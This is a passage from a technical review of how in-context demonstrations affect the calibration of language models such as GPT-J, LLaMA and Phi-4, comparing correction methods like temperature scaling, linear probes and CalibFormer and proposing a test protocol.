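The studies differ in several ways at once, so no comparison between them isolates one cause.

| Study | Models | k | Measure | Effect of more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA base models, 7–30 billion parameters | 0–8 | ECE | Often worse at first, then better |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Anthropic base models, 0.8–52 billion | 0 and 5 | ECE | Better |
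| Li and colleagues | Flan-T5-large, instruction-tuned | With and without | ECE, partly unreliable | Clearly better on 2 of 7 datasets |
| Dhar and colleagues | Three small instruction-tuned models | 3–15 | Smoothed ECE | Slightly better on average, erratic on single tasks |
| Dwivedi and Soni | Five instruction-tuned models | 0–8 | F1 only | Depends on the model |
| Dikaios and colleagues | Five small instruction-tuned models | 0–15 | Accuracy and related scores | Depends on the model and task |

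Whether demonstrations appear to raise or lower ECE can depend on which values of k are compared. For LLaMA-7B on SST-2, ECE rises by 10.4 points from k = 0 to k = 1 and by 2.6 points from k = 0 to k = 8, but falls by 7.8 points from k = 1 to k = 8. A curve therefore needs to include k = 0, k = 1 and enough larger values to show how ECE changes after the first demonstration.

Task format is probably the main reason Anthropic's models did well with no demonstrations. Their prompts listed the answers, and each answer was a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues consider it crucial that the model sees the options, because this avoids the competition between different wordings described earlier. The template for GPT-2 and GPT-J never named the labels or described the task, so the first demonstration had to convey both. It showed only one label, which may have encouraged the models to copy it.

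Model size is a less convincing explanation. Larger models were better calibrated within Anthropic's family, but the LLaMA models and GPT-J fall within the same range of sizes. Size could still matter for the small GPT-2, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as the smallest Anthropic model. Kadavath and colleagues left out smaller models because they performed poorly on many of the tests.

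Later training can't explain the difference between LLaMA and Anthropic's models either, because both sets are base models. But it may help explain the high errors of some instruction-tuned models. Kadavath and colleagues tested versions of their models trained further on human preferences, and these looked very badly calibrated before any adjustment, unlike nearly all the base models of Nakkiran and colleagues.

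Dhar and colleagues found that the choice of demonstrations had a larger effect than their number, k. Choosing the examples most similar to the query, instead of random ones, lowered average ECE by 7.4 points for Phi-4-mini-instruct, 2.9 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 1.9 for Qwen3.5-9B. The commercial model Gemini-2.5-Flash improved by 2.0 points on four of the tasks.

Most of Phi's improvement with similar examples seems to come from accuracy, which rose by 10.8 points on average. If Phi was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence also rose slightly, from about 85% to 88%. But on the set of Amazon reviews where similar examples raised Phi's ECE, they also raised it for Gemma, from 14.2% to 18.9%, and for Gemini.

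The definition of confidence matters most at k = 0, where raw probabilities can make a model look very underconfident. This may explain LLaMA-30B's falling error on AGNews, but it probably doesn't explain why LLaMA-7B's error on SST-2 jumps at k = 1. If LLaMA-7B was right at least half the time with no demonstrations, its ECE of 3.8% implies a mean confidence of at least 46%, which is more than twice LLaMA-30B's raw zero-shot confidence on any of the three tasks in the earlier table.

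### Which GPT-2 and GPT-J findings transfer

The finding that transfers best to newer models is that an average over tasks can hide large changes on individual tasks. GPT-J's mean ECE over ten datasets barely changed with k, while its ECE on single datasets changed by tens of points. In models released years later, Dhar and colleagues also found a fairly steady average and erratic individual curves. A user who wants to know how k affects calibration on a particular task has to measure it on that task.

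Accuracy is also a poor guide to calibration in newer models. GPT-J became more accurate but less well calibrated on SST-2, and Phi-4-mini-instruct became less well calibrated on When2Call with no change in accuracy. The two accuracy studies can therefore show where calibration is at risk, but not whether a model's confidence adjusts.

Like older base models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 Mini relied heavily on one label on MNLI when given few demonstrations. More demonstrations fixed this for Phi-4 Mini. GPT-J, by contrast, sometimes seemed to give one label more often as the number of demonstrations grew. Dikaios and colleagues don't report confidence, so it's unclear whether the newer models are as confident as GPT-J when they favor one label.

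The peak in error at k = 1 appears in only some cases. It occurs in LLaMA-7B on SST-2 and in GPT-J on several other tasks, but not in GPT-J on SST-2, and the causes may differ. Neither the averages of Dhar and colleagues nor the multiple-choice comparison of Kadavath and colleagues includes k = 1.

GPT-J had a higher average ECE than GPT-2, but this doesn't show that size was the cause, because the two models also differ in training data. Within Anthropic's family, where the design and training set-up stayed the same, larger models were usually better calibrated. The newer models' ECE values are also of little use for judging how confident GPT-J should have been, or the reverse, because GPT-J did worse than a constant guess on most of its twelve tasks, while the newer models can do many of theirs.

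## Correcting the confidence and testing the correction

If a model's mean confidence is 0.85 and its accuracy is 0.65, lowering the confidence to 0.65 or raising the accuracy to 0.85 would close the gap. Temperature scaling and similar methods rescale the confidence without changing any predictions, so any fall in ECE comes from better confidences. Bias correction changes which label the model predicts, so it can lower ECE just by raising accuracy. Its effect on ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy before and after the correction.

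### Temperature scaling and scaling-binning

Temperature scaling divides every label's score z by one number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

p(y) = exp(z_y / T) / Σ exp(z_u / T), with the sum over the label words.

A temperature T above 1 lowers the confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. For example, with two labels, a confidence of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1. Setting T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 7 to 1, or a confidence of 0.875. The experimenter chooses the T with the lowest log loss on labelled queries outside the test set.

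Scaling-binning, a 2019 method by Kumar and colleagues, starts by fitting a function g that turns each confidence c into a corrected one. It then sorts the corrected values into bins of equal count and replaces each value with the mean of its bin:

output(c) = (1 / n_b) Σ g(c_i), with the sum over the n_b fitting examples in the same bin as g(c).

With ten bins, the model can report at most ten different confidences.

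Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on the base model LLaMA-2-7B. They fitted each correction once at k = 0 and reused it at every k, fitted it separately at each k, or fitted it separately for each fixed prompt. The table shows the resulting ECEs, in percent, averaged over k = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8.

| Correction | SST-2 | CB | RTE | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 22.5 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
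| Temperature, fitted at k = 0 | 9.5 | 20.9 | 12.2 | 11.6 |
| Temperature, fitted at each k | 9.1 | 23.2 | 12.3 | 7.9 |
| Temperature, fitted for each prompt | 8.5 | 18.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Scaling-binning, fitted at k = 0 | 5.9 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| Scaling-binning, fitted at each k | 0.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Scaling-binning, fitted for each prompt | 0.7 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 1.4 |

The correction methods differ most on SST-2 with one demonstration, where ECE was 22.3% without correction, 19.7% with a temperature fitted on one-demonstration prompts, and 0.7% with scaling-binning.

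Small differences between the rows mean little. At k = 0 there are no demonstrations, so the three ways of fitting are the same procedure, yet their results differ by up to 1.6 points. Fitting scaling-binning at each k instead of only at k = 0 made a clear difference on SST-2 but not on the other tasks. Fitting a temperature for each prompt helped most on CB and RTE, but it requires new labelled data whenever the prompt changes.

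Zhang and colleagues say that scaling-binning brings ECE below 10%, but several values on CB and RTE are higher, up to 13.0%. The CB test set may be too small to show a lower ECE. The LLaMA models' zero-shot accuracies on CB are all multiples of 1/56, which suggests a test set of 56 queries. With that many queries, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences fill five bins evenly would have an average ECE of about 9%.

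Temperature scaling did surprisingly little on SST-2 at k = 1. On a two-label task, the best temperature makes overconfidence and underconfidence cancel on the fitting data if we weight each prediction by the size of its log odds. An ECE of 19.7% after fitting suggests that there were large errors in opposite directions, that the fit stopped too early, or that it did not generalize to the test queries.

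The bins can't have removed general overconfidence either, because replacing each value with its bin's mean leaves the overall mean unchanged. The improvement must come from a more flexible g or from opposite errors that cancel inside a bin. Testing g without the bins would distinguish between these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues report neither log loss nor AUROC for the corrected confidences, so the comparison doesn't show whether those confidences still help separate right answers from wrong ones.

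### Corrections that change the label

Contextual calibration, described in the background section, divides each label's probability by the probability it gets on an empty query. Generative calibration divides by a different estimate of the label preference, the average label probability over 100 texts that the model writes itself:

corrected p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) / p(y).

On a two-label task, this moves the decision threshold from 1 to p(Positive) / p(Negative). The model answers "Positive" only if the odds for "Positive" exceed that ratio.

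*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* reports results for twelve models on twelve tasks. The models include GPT-J and the 774-million- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of GPT-2, but not the small GPT-2. The correction raised macro-F1 by up to 27 points, with the largest gain for the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 at k = 2. It also made the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 less sensitive to the choice of demonstrations. On AGNews, the standard deviation of that model's score fell from 0.25 to 0.03, compared with 0.10 under contextual calibration. The main results give only macro-F1, so they don't show whether confidence came closer to accuracy.

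The method assumes that all labels are equally common in the test set. Suppose one of two labels covers 80% of cases and the model's predictions already reflect this. On a query with no evidence either way, its confidence of 0.8 in that label is correct, but the correction would lower it to 0.5. On a dataset as imbalanced as hate_speech18, the correction could make calibration worse.

Linear probe calibration learns the correction from labelled examples. Abbas, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration*, transform the vector p of label probabilities into

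softmax(A p + b),

and choose the matrix A and the vector b to minimise log loss on extra labelled queries. They treat contextual calibration as a special case, in which b is zero and A comes from the empty query instead of from training. The table gives accuracy and then ECE, in percent, for GPT-J at k = 0. SST-5 has five levels of film-review sentiment, and TREC has six types of question.

| Dataset | No correction | Contextual | Linear probe |
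|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 66.3 / 5.9 | 58.0 / 19.7 | 74.3 / 4.6 |
| SST-5 | 33.7 / 22.5 | 40.7 / 9.3 | 46.0 / 9.7 |
| AGNews | 36.0 / 28.6 | 56.0 / 6.9 | 64.3 / 5.8 |
| TREC | 24.7 / 29.3 | 40.0 / 11.1 | 70.7 / 16.1 |
| DBPedia | 19.7 / 27.1 | 48.0 / 22.8 | 69.3 / 5.0 |
| RTE | 55.6 / 4.7 | 52.4 / 8.3 | 56.7 / 4.2 |

The linear probe lowered ECE on all six tasks, but not always in the same way. On AGNews, GPT-J's mean confidence could have stayed at about 64% while its accuracy rose to that level. On DBPedia, mean confidence was at most 47% before the correction and at least 64% after it, so confidence must have risen along with accuracy.

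Contextual calibration raised ECE and lowered accuracy on SST-2 and RTE. The softmax in its formula may partly explain the higher ECE. If the model favors neither label on the empty query, there is nothing to correct, but the formula still lowers a confidence of 0.90 on a two-label task to 0.83.

Abbas and colleagues tabulate accuracy but not ECE for GPT-J with demonstrations and for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 at every k. The linear probe raised GPT-J's mean accuracy over seven tasks by 21.5 points at k = 0 but by only 6.7 points at k = 8. Its effect on ECE may shrink in the same way, so we can't reliably infer its effect at larger k from the zero-shot results.

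These gains also depend on extra labelled examples and on tuning. For GPT-J at k = 0, the probe used between 30 and 300 labelled examples per task. DBPedia has 14 labels, so A and b contain 210 numbers, which is a lot to learn from the 30 examples used when the prompt had demonstrations. Abbas and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for each experiment and tried different random seeds to find better demonstrations for the fitting prompts.

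They justify the method partly by pointing out that the larger GPT-2's label probabilities on SST-2 were close to an even split, which they call unreliable. But this model was right only 57% to 66% of the time, and a calibrated model with that accuracy should assign low confidence to its predictions.

Correcting a label preference doesn't necessarily improve calibration in newer models either. Dhar and colleagues tested a method that estimates the preference by predicting each demonstration's label from the other demonstrations. With random demonstrations, the method raised Phi-4-mini-instruct's average ECE from 25.7% to 27.8%.

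### Adding noise to the parameters

Zhao, Sakai and Inoue's method, NoisyICL, mixes each parameter matrix θ of the model with random noise:

θ' = (1 − λ) θ + λ N(0, σ²).

N(0, σ²) is a matrix of random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 0.02, the same as both models' parameters had before training. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, and at λ = 1 the matrices are pure noise. For each model and dataset, the researchers tried 24 values of λ and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on the validation set. At k = 4 the chosen values ranged from 0.002, which barely changes the model, to 0.2.

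With four demonstrations, the noise lowered mean ECE over the twelve test sets from 25.85% to 20.36% for GPT-J and from 23.64% to 18.70% for GPT-2. Mean accuracy rose by 4.2 points for GPT-J and 4.7 points for GPT-2. GPT-J's mean ECE also fell with no demonstrations (from 25.5% to 20.1%) and with two (from 26.8% to 22.9%).

A few datasets account for most of the improvement. For GPT-J, about three quarters of the total fall came from poem_sentiment and the two SemEval tasks, where accuracy rose by 8 to 23 points. For GPT-2, the largest falls were on the three hate-speech datasets.

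GPT-J's ECE rose on Ethos and tweet_eval_hate, by 0.3 points or less. GPT-2's rose on four datasets:

| Dataset | ECE without noise | ECE with noise | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval laptops | 15.0 | 25.4 | −2.5 |
| MRPC | 23.0 | 26.1 | −1.9 |
| SST-2 | 1.9 | 3.1 | +2.1 |
| SemEval restaurants | 17.9 | 18.7 | +5.3 |

Choosing λ by accuracy helps explain the SemEval laptops result. On the validation set, the chosen noise raised GPT-2's accuracy by 4.2 points, but ECE was already 2 points worse and macro-F1 was 7 points lower. Choosing λ by log loss instead might have avoided this value. On MRPC, the chosen λ lowered GPT-2's validation accuracy by 9 points even though λ = 0 was among the candidates, so the search seems to have been unreliable.

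Noise does more than flatten the probabilities, because it also changes predictions, which flattening can't do. On SemEval restaurants, GPT-J's accuracy and macro-F1 both rose by 13 points. On poem_sentiment, accuracy rose by 23 points but macro-F1 by only 1, which suggests that GPT-J mostly gave the common label more often.

Flattening could still explain much of the change in confidence. The formula also shrinks the matrix that turns the network's final state into token scores, which flattens the probabilities. At λ = 0.2, this shrinking alone has the same effect as a temperature of 1.25. Zhao, Sakai and Inoue found that stronger noise spread the next-token probabilities more evenly on an empty input. They interpreted this as a reduction in bias, but flattening would also spread the probabilities more evenly.

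On Ethos and tweet_eval_hate, the noise seems mostly to have flattened GPT-2's output probabilities. Accuracy rose only to about 50%, while maximum mean confidence fell from about 90% to 76% and 72%, respectively. ECE was still 25.5% and 21.6%. Assigning a confidence of 0.5 to every answer from the unmodified GPT-2 would have given ECEs of about 4% and 8%, because when confidence is constant, ECE is the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy.

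The same calculation can be done for every dataset. Using each unmodified model's validation accuracy as its confidence on every test query would have given a mean ECE at k = 4 of about 3.4% for GPT-J and 3.3% for GPT-2. This correction needs the same validation labels as the search for λ and leaves less than a fifth of the ECE that remained with noise. A constant confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but this result shows how much of the ECE a very simple correction could have removed.

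Three controls would help to separate the effects of noise:

- Apply a temperature to the unmodified model so that its mean confidence equals the noisy model's. If its ECE is just as low, flattening is enough to explain the improvement.
- Shrink the parameters to (1 − λ) θ without adding noise, which shows whether the random part matters.
- Fit a temperature to both models on the validation set and compare their log loss on the test set. If the noisy model still has the lower log loss, its probabilities contain something that flattening alone can't provide.

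### Using the demonstrations as a validation set

The corrections above either need labelled queries in addition to the demonstrations or ignore labels altogether. Dhar and colleagues' CalibFormer uses the labels already in the prompt. As a language model processes the prompt, it assigns probabilities to the possible labels for each demonstration before reaching the actual label. Comparing these probabilities with the actual labels shows how well calibrated the model is on this task with this prompt.

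At each position, CalibFormer receives five numbers:

- the probabilities of the model's top two labels;
- whether the model's previous prediction was right;
- the probability it gave to the previous correct label, and the squared error of that probability.

A small transformer with 0.61 million parameters takes this sequence as input and outputs the probability that the language model's answer to the query is correct. The method then finds the temperature that gives the predicted label this probability. Changing the temperature doesn't change the predicted label, so any fall in ECE comes from the change in confidence.

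Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on three language models and ten datasets, then tested it on other models and tasks without retraining. The table gives mean ECE, in percent, for CalibFormer and for a single temperature fitted to the model's predictions on the demonstrations in each prompt.

| Model | Demonstrations | Uncorrected | Temperature | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | similar | 18.3 | 8.4 | 6.1 |
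| Phi-4-mini-instruct | random | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | similar | 10.2 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | random | 12.2 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

For Phi-4-mini-instruct, temperature scaling alone achieved about four fifths or more of CalibFormer's improvement. This is a much better result than Zhang and colleagues found, although the models, tasks and fitting data all differ. The errors here are smoothed ECEs, so they aren't directly comparable with the binned ECEs for GPT-2 and GPT-J. With only 200 to 300 queries per run, some of the remaining error may be due to chance.

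CalibFormer sometimes makes a well-calibrated model worse. On the Amazon reviews with similar demonstrations, the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 4.3% to 6.3%.

A simpler method, logistic regression on summary statistics of the same predictions, might work nearly as well as CalibFormer. In a test over three models, CalibFormer reduced mean ECE from 18.1% to 5.4%, and logistic regression reduced it to 5.7%. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible and needs more data, reduced it only to 11.1%.

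Dhar and colleagues did not test the method on GPT-2 or GPT-J. It is least suited to k = 1, where GPT-J had some of its largest errors, because the prompt then contains only one past prediction to learn from. In training, they scored CalibFormer only on predictions with at least five earlier demonstrations, and the smallest k they tested was 3.

### A test protocol

A fair test of a correction for GPT-2 or GPT-J could follow these steps:

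1. **Separate the data.** Use one set of labelled texts for demonstrations, one for fitting the correction and one for testing. Choose λ, learning rates and random seeds on the fitting data, preferably by log loss.
2. **Fit separately at each k.** GPT-J's ECE on tweet_eval_hate fell so much between k = 1 and k = 16 that one temperature is unlikely to suit both. Testing a correction from k = 0 at other values of k is a useful extra, because it shows whether the user can avoid refitting.
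3. **State what a fit covers.** If users will keep one prompt, fit and test the correction on that prompt, because pooling can hide its errors.
4. **Include simple comparisons.** Besides the uncorrected model, test a single temperature and a constant confidence equal to the accuracy on the fitting data. For methods that change predictions, add a classifier that ignores the query and gives each label its frequency in the fitting data.
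5. **Give every method the same labels.** Extra labelled examples could also go into the prompt. In one comparison by Abbas and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 had four demonstrations on SST-2 and ten more labelled examples. It reached an accuracy of 86.2% when the linear probe used the ten examples, but 68.9% when they became extra demonstrations.
6. **Report log loss beside ECE**, along with the other measures recommended earlier, before and after the correction. Bootstrap the difference on the same test queries.

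Log loss matters because the constant confidence is hard to beat on ECE. Suppose a two-label model has 95% accuracy and a confidence of 0.99 on half of the queries, and 65% accuracy and a confidence of 0.85 on the other half.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.85 (uncorrected) | 12% | 0.505 |
| 0.80 for every query | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.95 and 0.65 (fully corrected) | 0% | 0.423 |

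ECE can't distinguish the last two rows, but log loss is lower for the correction that preserves the difference between easy and hard queries. A correction with lower log loss than the constant confidence has kept some of the model's information about which answers are more likely to be correct.
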